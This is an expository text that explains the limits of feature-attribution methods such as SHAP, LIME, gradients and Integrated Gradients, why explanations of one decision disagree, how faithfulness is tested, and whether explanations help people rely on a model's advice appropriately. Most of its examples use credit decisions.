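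The opposite mistake is also possible. In one of their examples, each quantity in a chain directly influences only the next. For instance, education might influence occupation, which influences income, which influences repayment. Once the bank knows the income, education adds nothing to its predictions of repayment. But education does improve predictions from sets of features that leave out income, so the prediction-error version of SHAP gives it a share of the credit.

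An auditor who wants a model to ignore sex cannot rely on a SHAP score of zero for sex in one applicant's case. The score does not establish demographic parity, a common standard of fairness that requires predictions to be statistically independent of sex. It also does not establish counterfactual fairness, which requires predictions to stay the same under an intervention that changes a person's sex.

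### From a score to the effect of a change

In the linear bank model from the previous section, the attribution score for income is easy to misread because its sign doesn't indicate whether more income would help. The refused applicant got −0.3 for a below-average income of 30,000 euros, and an applicant with 50,000 euros would get +0.3. But an extra 10,000 euros would raise either applicant's credit score by 0.3.

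Somebody who knows that the model is linear can correct for this by dividing the attribution by the distance from the average: −0.3 / (3 − 4) = 0.3 per 10,000 euros. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no such correction exists for richer models. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
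- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution that its own term would get alone.

They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user has two rival descriptions of the model near the case, such as "the score rises with this input" and "the score falls with this input". The user sees the attribution and chooses between them by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that fit the description. The theorem states that

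specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives a total score of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), as does always giving the same answer (1 + 0). No rule based on the attribution guarantees a higher total.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one input, such as the share of income that goes on debt payments. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If an applicant at 45 per cent scores 0.6 and the average is 0.7, the attribution is −0.1. Suppose that two models both give a score of 0.6 at 45 per cent, but the score is rising with the debt share at that point in one model and falling in the other. Each model's scores far from 45 per cent can be adjusted until its average is 0.7. Both models then give the applicant an attribution of −0.1, although paying off a little debt would lower the score in the first and raise it in the second. The same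 construction works with more inputs, because a model can ignore all but one of them.

One can combine any behaviour near the case with any attribution by bending the curve further. The theorem requires only that the type of model can represent curves made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

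Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the inference their theorem undermines. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study which patients cancer trials should admit, and concluded that admission criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment affects survival. In general, a value near zero doesn't support that conclusion.

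Attributions that fail in the worst case could still be right most of the time, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. They took very simple models of the form axⁿ − x and drew the number a at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope had different signs in more than a quarter but fewer than half of the models.

They then tested neural networks trained in the usual way on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They moved one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output. This showed them whether increasing the input really raised the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input.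 SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting these answers in almost every comparison. On the tables, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. On the images, where each input was a single pixel, no method clearly beat guessing.

Part of this result comes from the decision rule in the first test, which treated a high attribution as a sign that increasing the input raises the output. As the bank example shows, that rule fails even for a linear model whenever an applicant is below average on a helpful input. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each input's minimum than when it was the average. Nobody is below the minimum, so the sign of the attribution then matches the slope in any linear model. The experiment therefore can't separate errors caused by complicated models from errors caused by the rule. Still, Bilodeau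 and colleagues took the rule from published applications, so the poor results do apply to the way people use these scores.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they don't depend on distant cases. A gradient correctly shows whether the output rises or falls after a sufficiently small change in the input, but the user may not know how small that change must be.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. A bank that wants to tell an applicant whether lower debts would raise the score can submit the same application with lower debts. Many more queries are needed when many inputs may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect whether the model reacts to it more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives. This assumes a known limit on how steeply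 the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask only whether a user can learn anything from an explanation about the model's other outputs. This is a much weaker requirement than a correct prediction about one change.

Their definition of an informative explanation starts with the set of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees, or all trees up to a certain size. Learning the output for one case rules out every model that gives a different output there. Learning the explanation rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it reduces the combinations of outputs that the remaining models could give for a random sample of other cases. It is uninformative if, for a sample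 of any size, every combination that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still tell the user nothing new, as with "the score is 0.61 because the model's output is 0.61".

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if all the user knows is that the model is a differentiable function. Any such function that agrees with the real model on the explained case can be changed to have the real model's gradient there, while keeping its own outputs on any finite sample of other cases. The change is confined to a ball around the explained case that is small enough to contain none of the sample. Near the centre of the ball, the real model replaces the function, and the two join smoothly before the edge. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out none of the function's outputs on the sample.

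If the slope of the function changes by at most β per unit, the output at a distance d can differ from the gradient's straight-line prediction by at most βd²/2. A limit on the function's steepness doesn't help, because a small, rapid ripple can change the slope at one point while leaving everything else almost unchanged. If an applicant scores 0.61, the slope is −0.01 per percentage point of debt, and β is 0.001, then cutting debt by 5 points would bring the score to 0.66, give or take 0.0125. For a cut of 20 points the margin is 0.20, as large as the predicted improvement, so the gradient no longer guarantees any improvement.

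SHAP can also be fooled, even though it depends on outputs far from the explained case. The proof relies on the fact that marginal SHAP uses only the average output over all cases and the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the explained case. If the inputs are continuous, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such case. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around each sampled case and give it any output that was possible before the explanation. This shifts the average slightly, but adjusting the outputs in another region restores it, so the SHAP scores stay exactly the same.

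A tree of limited depth can run out of end points with which to correct the average. Suppose a tree has a single split, and so two outputs. The applicant's output is 0.2 and the SHAP scores add up to −0.3, which means that the average output is 0.5. If a share p of all applicants is on the other side of the split, their output must be 0.2 + 0.3/p. If that share is at least half, their output can't exceed 0.8, whereas before the explanation it could have been anything. For a tree of depth K, Günther and colleagues arrange the sample so that the tree needs all of its 2ᴷ end points to fit it, leaving none to correct the average.

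Being "informative" is a weak requirement, though. A tree of depth 30 can have more than a billion end points, and under the theorem SHAP is informative for it even if the explanation excludes almost nothing. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary condition for a useful explanation and leave open how much information a user needs. The user also has to know the limit on depth, which a bank's customers normally don't.

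A single SHAP explanation of an additive model gives only one point on each input's curve, even though SHAP recovers the model's parts exactly, as Bordt and von Luxburg showed. An attribution of −0.10 for debts at 45 per cent of income doesn't show the curve's value at 40 per cent. If the curves can have any number of steps, the tree argument works here as well, because one can change the curve near the sampled values and then correct its average somewhere else.

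Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations. A hundred explained applicants give a hundred points on each curve, and between those points an unrestricted curve can take any shape. An analyst who joins the points is assuming that the curve is smooth, which may well be right but can't be inferred from SHAP.

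The same framework covers anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor with a precision of 100 per cent is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because every case that meets its conditions gets the same decision. At 95 per cent it is uninformative for such trees, since the exceptions might be the cases the user wants to know about. A counterfactual is informative if it is the closest case with a different decision, because everyone closer must then get the same decision as the applicant. Practical software doesn't guarantee this, and without that guarantee a counterfactual for a model of unlimited complexity establishes the decision for only one hypothetical person.

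### Are real models better behaved?

These proofs rely on functions with tiny boxes and sudden ripples, and the objection that training rarely produces such functions has some force. In Günther and colleagues' framework, even a far-fetched model stays on the list until the explanation rules it out with certainty. They leave for future research a version in which the user could dismiss models as improbable. "Uninformative" therefore means that nothing follows for certain, and a conclusion drawn from a SHAP score may still usually be true.

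The scores can still mislead when a model is smooth in the ordinary sense. A common requirement is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how steeply the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem on SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds if all the models meet this requirement. Létoffé and colleagues constructed a continuous counterpart of the two-input tree that also meets it. Both inputs range from 0 to 2, and the case to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. With α = 1/4, raising input 1 from there increases the output by 2 per unit, while changing input 2 alone has no effect. The SHAP scores are again 0 for input 1 and 0.25 for input 2. Létoffé and colleagues also outline how to round off the corners so that the function can be differentiated any number of times.

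This example consists of four pieces that join without a jump. It has no ripples, but it does need steep slopes. In one corner, the output changes by 8 per unit of input 1, and larger misleading scores require even steeper slopes. Within this family, a strict limit on steepness would keep the error small.

Correlated inputs can make SHAP uninformative even for very simple models. Günther and colleagues consider a model that divides two inputs into a grid and gives each square one output. SHAP is informative if the data cover the whole grid. But if the two inputs are always equal, as when a bank records the same quantity twice, all real cases lie on the diagonal. Marginal SHAP still uses the outputs for squares off the diagonal. Changing those outputs can produce any SHAP scores that the model type allows, without changing the decision for any real person. For models whose average output is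 known to be zero, the user then learns nothing about real cases from SHAP.

Some models trained in practice can also give different decisions for nearly identical cases. Günther and colleagues plot the decisions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The counterfactual in their plot gets a different decision from the original case, but the decision flips back after a very small step away from the counterfactual. In a shallow tree, the counterfactual and the cases around it all get the same decision. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues offer some support for the optimists. Gradients and LIME did better on tables than on images, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because the networks trained on tables were less complicated. But their networks were small, and they found no way to tell in advance when a method would work.

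A bank could measure how well its own model behaves and report the result. Günther and colleagues suggest reporting two numbers with a gradient: a radius around the applicant, and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that the two numbers make the gradient informative even for a class of models where it is not informative alone. Somebody has to establish that the limit holds, which takes more than computing the gradient.

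How much certainty a user needs depends on what they will do with the answer. Günther and colleagues do not object to using attributions to explore data or debug code, where an occasional wrong lead may not be a serious problem. A developer who follows a false clue about an X-ray model loses an afternoon, but an applicant who reads "debts: −0.10" may spend a year paying off debts before applying again, even though the score doesn't guarantee that this will help.

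## Why do explanations of one decision disagree, and can tests show which is right?

One explanation of a refusal may give debts as the main reason, while another explanation of the same refusal gives late payments. The two may come from different methods, two runs of the same method, or different models that are equally accurate. Only some of these disagreements mean that one explanation is wrong.

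### Different methods on one model

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They said two explanations disagreed if they had different top inputs, put them in a different order, or gave the same input opposite signs. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees didn't mind if only the numbers differed, since LIME coefficients and SHAP values measure different things.

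Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. Besides LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the input's value. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on the records of 4,937 defendants to reproduce the high or low risk ratings of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They used rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair of methods ranked the seven inputs, with 1 meaning identical orders and −1 opposite ones. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the correlation was negative for several defendants. Random sampling can't explain this, because they computed SHAP exactly from all 128 subsets of inputs and gave the other methods enough samples that adding more made little difference.

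The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods worked with patches or single pixels. The correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which both used patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which used single pixels.

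Some of this disagreement arises because the methods correctly answer different questions. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. In the linear bank model from the earlier sections, the slopes are 0.3 and −0.5, but Gradient × Input gives 0.9 and −1.0, the same as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. An input with a steep slope but a small value ranks high by slope and low by contribution.

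In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The participants chose SHAP most often (66.7 per cent) and Gradient × Input least often (7.0 per cent). About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. A further 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation matches this network. Choosing by intuition could also lead a developer to discard the explanation that reveals a fault.

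According to the paper's summary, 86 per cent of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people who had faced the problem at work. Of these, seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Random sampling and settings

LIME explains a decision by fitting a linear model to random variants of the case, so a second run can give a different explanation. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, ran LIME repeatedly on 50 cases per dataset and compared the top five inputs from each run. They divided the number of inputs that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.77 on COMPAS data, 0.67 on census data about income and 0.65 on German credit data. Two lists that share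 four of their five inputs score 4/6, or 0.67, so on the credit data roughly one of the top five changed from run to run. Chugh and colleagues raised the credit figure to 0.78 by choosing variants that would most reduce uncertainty about the linear model's coefficients.

SHAP varies for a similar reason, because the software usually fills in unknown inputs from a random sample of other people. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it five times on the same model and case, each time with a new sample of 100 people, a size common in the official tutorials. For one applicant whom the model rejected with high confidence, the first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run had three entirely different inputs at the top: savings, the current account and credit history.

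That applicant is an extreme example. With the same type of neural network on the same German credit data, the top input stayed the same in about 96 per cent of runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top input differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs, although the attributions changed little. Several inputs probably had nearly equal attributions, so small changes reordered them. A bank that reports only the top few reasons would pass on the new order without showing how close the attributions were.

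Larger samples make SHAP more stable but take longer. Even with samples of 100, a single run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A faster option is to replace the sample with a few typical profiles, which software finds by grouping similar people. This nearly eliminated the variation between runs but often changed the explanation. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three inputs differed by more than a set threshold from those calculated with the full training data in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for random samples. A bank that tested its explanations only by rerunning them would miss these differences and prefer the typical profiles.

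### How an input is encoded

Developers often sort ages into ranges or merge small categories before they train or explain a model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects SHAP, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars from American census data. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important input. When the researchers divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range, age fell to fifth place, even though the model was the same.

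In their invented example, a 30-year-old applies for a loan. An age of 30 may be unusually low among the bank's customers, but most of them are under 50. When the applicant's age is given only as "under 50", the applicant looks more like the people in the comparison, so there is less of a difference to attribute to age.

When Hwang, Bell and colleagues also retrained the model on each new encoding, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. The dataset has only eight features, but the ranking is much longer because a feature such as occupation is split into one yes-or-no input per occupation. This larger shift reflects both the new encoding and the new model. Merging White and Black respondents into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. An auditor who saw only that explanation would learn nothing about how the model treats the two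 groups.

### Equally accurate models

Model multiplicity means that many models fit the data equally well but differ in individual predictions or in their reasons. Suppose borrowers with heavy debts nearly always have late payments too. A model that relies mainly on debts and one that relies mainly on late payments will be about equally accurate, so the data give little reason to choose between them. The two models may disagree about an unusual applicant, and that disagreement could help the applicant contest a refusal. They may also refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

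*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often explanations differ between models that make the same prediction. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and kept only the test cases on which all five agreed, about 68 per cent on average. It then made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of the models' SHAP rankings. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of comparisons, and 76.8 per cent of pairs differed in at least one of the top three inputs.

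Explanations from two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, but those from a tree-based model and the logistic regression had only 0.42. On census data about income, explanations for XGBoost, a tree-based model, mostly listed marital status, family relationship and occupation, while those for the logistic regression listed education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign only in the logistic regression's explanation.

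One cause is that the two types of model can't learn all the same patterns. If education raises income more for people with long experience, decision trees can represent that. Logistic regression adds up separate terms, so it has to spread the effect over education, experience and whatever correlates with them. The logistic regressions were also slightly less accurate, at 79 per cent on average against 82 to 83 per cent for the trees, and may have missed something.

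In another experiment, which Thackshanaramana considers the central result, two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.37 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But with its default settings XGBoost makes no random choices during training, so the two models were probably identical. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much tree-based models differ in general. Neural networks do start from random parameters, and the correlation between two of them was below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of comparisons, against 10.0 per cent for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7 per cent for pairs of linear ones.

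Two explanations of the same decision can disagree and both be right if they describe different models. A refused loan applicant needs the explanation of the model the bank used. That explanation becomes misleading if the bank presents it as a finding about what makes people default, because another model with the same accuracy might have led to a different explanation.

### Retraining

A self-learning model may change after one of its decisions has been explained. Banks retrain their models as new repayment records arrive, and some systems keep learning while in use. Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested the mildest form of such change by retraining models on the same data with new random seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new SHAP sample did on datasets of 392 and 988 records, but the new sample changed them more on datasets of about 45,000 records.

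Suppose the bank retrains its linear model and gets new weights:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.4 × missed payments − 0.9

The applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments now scores −0.2, which is still below the threshold of zero. Under the old model, marginal SHAP gave −0.3 for income and −0.5 for missed payments. Under the new model, it gives −0.5 and −0.4, so income has become the main reason, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

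Advice based on an old model can also fail after the model changes. The old model would have accepted this applicant with an income of about 33,400 euros, but the requirement is now 34,000 euros. If the applicant reaches the earlier figure and applies again, the new model gives a score of −0.03 and the bank refuses.

The bank may not see this in its accuracy figures. If the old and new models disagree on 20 of 1,000 test applicants, and each is right about 10 of them, their accuracy is the same. To notice the problem, the bank would have to keep the old model's advice and check it against the new model. It could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

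### Why there is no answer key

When two methods disagree about the same model, researchers usually can't compare both with the true contributions of the inputs. Krishna and colleagues point out that these are typically unavailable for the complex models that people need explained. Researchers can check whether software has calculated a method's own formula correctly, for instance by comparing sampled SHAP values with exact ones, but this doesn't show whether SHAP's formula, a gradient or something else gives the contribution that the user had in mind. Even the linear bank model, whose every number is known, had several correct attributions. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

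### Deleting inputs

The most common test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. For images, the deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the score falls. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order and measures how fast the score rises.

Both tests need a replacement for each missing pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

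The best-scoring explanation method can depend on how the test changes the inputs, and this has been proved even for linear models. If the test sets deleted inputs to zero, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best possible score. If it adds random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. For example, take the function 2a + 5b with a = 4 and b = 1. Setting a to zero changes the output by 8, and setting b to zero changes it by 5, so a looks more important. Shifting each input by 0.5 changes the output by 1 for a and 2.5 for b, so b looks more important. Methods score best when the test makes the same kind of comparison they do.

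*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper on models trained on databases, acknowledges that its faithfulness test removed inputs in the same way as all but one of the methods it tested. The three methods that gave similar rankings also got similar scores, while the exception got very different ones. The exception may have been less faithful, or its scores may have differed only because it did not remove inputs the way the test did.

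Like marginal SHAP, deletion can create cases unlike any in the training data. In experiments by Picard and colleagues, the insertion test ranked methods more consistently than the deletion test, but 80 per cent of its score came from images far from normal ones. The networks also confidently recognised objects in many images that consisted entirely of replacement pixels. Replacements that removed more information produced stranger images. Picard and colleagues improved on this trade-off by generating a replacement image that activates as few of the network's features as possible.

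Another solution is to retrain the model without the top-ranked inputs and measure how much accuracy it loses. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five explanation methods this way on census income and credit card default data. It removed 5 to 50 per cent of the inputs and calculated the area under the accuracy curve. The test barely separated the methods, with areas from 0.394 to 0.401 on the census data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. Another limitation is that the retrained model can use a correlated input in place of a deleted one, and it isn't the model that made the decision. Katakam's version also averages the attributions over all cases, so it can't show whether the explanation for one applicant is right.

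### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no correct answer. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the saliency maps before and after. A second version trains the network on random labels, so it can't learn anything real about the categories. If the maps hardly change, they must depend mainly on the image. Picard and colleagues note that the test identified methods with this fault. Such a method might produce a clear outline of a dog for a network that can't recognise dogs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still describes a version of the test as a common check.

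Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model. SHAP values change when a decision tree's outputs change, but SHAP can still give a value of zero to the input that determines the output, as it did for the two-input tree in the previous section.

A later criticism is that a correct method can fail the test. For a linear model, Gradient × Input gives each pixel's exact contribution compared with a black image, so a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights. For a white digit on a black background, the digit's outline will appear in the maps of both the trained and the randomised model. A similarity measure that responds to outlines would count the maps as alike, so the method would fail even though both maps are right.

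### Planted shortcuts and synthetic data

Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained a model on pictures of wolves in snow. The tester first has to confirm that the model uses the shortcut, for example by adding snow to pictures of huskies and seeing whether the output changes. The tester can then check whether an explanation reveals the shortcut.

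In a more demanding 2022 study of this kind, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods they tested did poorly when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods sometimes pointed to a shortcut even in models that didn't rely on it. Tests with planted shortcuts can also miss problems, because a method that reveals snow may overlook a subtler pattern that nobody thought to plant.

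Synthetic data go further, since the researcher writes the rule that produces every outcome. Katakam generated 5,000 cases with 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the outcome, and trained neural networks on them. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the answers calculated from the rule:

| Method | Linear rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|
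| Katakam's own method | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 |

LIME's score fell because it fits a linear model. But these scores measure agreement with the rule behind the data, which may differ from what the networks learned. On the data with interactions, the networks reproduced the labels of all their training cases, including the labels with random errors, but classified only 84 per cent of new cases correctly. They may have fitted some of the errors by using irrelevant inputs. A method that identified those inputs as important would be faithful to the network but score lower.

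The answer key also favours one definition of a contribution. Katakam calculated each input's contribution by multiplying its slope in the true rule by its distance from its average. One rule includes x₀x₁ + x₂. If the inputs are independent with an average of zero, and a case has the values 1, 1.5 and 1, the key gives 1.5 to each of the first two inputs and 1 to the third. The exact SHAP values for this part of the rule are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, because SHAP splits the product between its two inputs. SHAP would therefore rank the third input first and get a lower mark, even if the network had learned the rule perfectly.

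When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product reviews, they avoided the first of these problems by taking the correct answers from the models themselves, which requires models simple enough to read. Researchers are still working on better answer keys. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) derives them from interventions on the inputs for images, time series and tables.

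### When the tests disagree

The many imperfect tests of explanations often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that the method with the best score on one test often has the worst on another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, a 2026 position paper, cites a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 measures in 7,560 combinations, in which conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable. In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, two of the faithfulness measures did not correlate with any of the others.

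Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a small example that shows how this can happen without any measurement error. A model has four yes-or-no inputs, and its score is 20 when all are "yes". Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three tests then compare three explanations:

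- **Infidelity** compares each attribution with the drop in the score when that input alone is switched off, and averages the squared errors.
- **Sufficiency** keeps only the two highest-ranked inputs. The score should stay high.
- **Comprehensiveness** switches off the two highest-ranked inputs. The score should fall a long way.

| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Score with only the top two (high is good) | Score without the top two (low is good) |
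|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Each explanation does best on one test. Input 1 matters most when only one input changes, but removing inputs 3 and 4 together has a larger effect than removing inputs 1 and 2 together. More precise measurements would not change these results, because the tests measure different things.

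Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A list of attributions doesn't specify whether it predicts the effect of changing one input, names inputs that are sufficient for the output, or names inputs that are necessary for it. They recommend choosing the test based on the explanation's purpose.

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and different methods can select different reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Overdue debts add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the overdue debts and the inquiries. But if the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds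 by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. A test that changes one factor at a time would therefore be more useful to an applicant looking for errors.

Testing an explanation by changing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter. Suppose a model imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test would assign no importance to either factor, even though together they cause the whole penalty.

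### What agreement between methods shows

Since no single test is decisive, a user may look for explanations on which several methods agree. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients give identical results for any linear model with a baseline of zero, so their agreement there is not additional evidence. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs for altered cases, and they may share errors when those cases are unrealistic. Katakam calls agreement between methods a circular test, because methods can score well by resembling each other.

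Developers can deliberately make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control during training, alongside accuracy. If a bank trained its model this way, agreement between the chosen methods would show that the training had worked, but it would not be independent evidence that the explanations were right.

Agreement is more informative when the methods make different comparisons. If gradients, SHAP and a counterfactual search all rank debt as the most important factor, then its importance doesn't depend on whether the comparison is with a slightly changed application, the average applicant or the nearest application that would be accepted. For the reasons given in the previous section, the user still can't infer how much a particular reduction in debt would improve the score.

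Researchers can also compare explanations across models. Thackshanaramana calculated the average correlation between four models' SHAP rankings for each case, then compared the rankings with those of a fifth model. When the average was above 0.7, the fifth model's explanation agreed 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when it was below 0.5. A high average suggests that the reasons don't depend much on which model the bank chose. But all five explanations came from SHAP, so they could share its errors.

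## Do explanations help people judge a model's advice?

In many high-stakes settings, a model gives advice and a person decides. A doctor sees the model's diagnosis next to the X-ray, or a loan officer sees a recommendation next to the application. Developers hope that an explanation will help these people notice when the advice is wrong.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Average accuracy doesn't measure appropriate reliance. Suppose a model is right about 75 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer handles them in one of three ways:

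| | Right advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice overridden (of 25) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With explanations | 68 | 5 | 73 |
| Agreeing every time | 75 | 0 | 75 |

Explanations make this officer more accurate but halve the number of errors caught, and blind agreement gives the best score of all.

Trust is no better as a measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Counting agreement has a similar flaw, because someone who agrees with the advice might have reached the same decision alone. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in the paper, 20 therefore recorded a decision both before and after the advice. Researchers can then take the cases where the first decision differed from the advice, and count how often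 people switched to correct advice and how often they kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong.

### Transparent models and highlighted words

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. A model's own formula is perfectly faithful to it, so these experiments are a useful limiting case for post-hoc explanations, although they didn't test a post-hoc method.

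In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Compared with people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, they were slightly more confident in their model's predictions but followed them no more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was too high. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who saw only the prediction. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

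Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and two further experiments supported this. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The first result also suggests that asking people for an initial decision, as most studies of appropriate reliance do, may itself help them catch errors.

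Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in earlier studies where explanations had made people more accurate, the model was much more accurate than the people. People in such studies could improve just by agreeing with the model more often. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

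Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews could be the influential words that LIME had picked out. On the beer reviews, the results were:

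| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with the model's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, plus LIME highlights | 88% |

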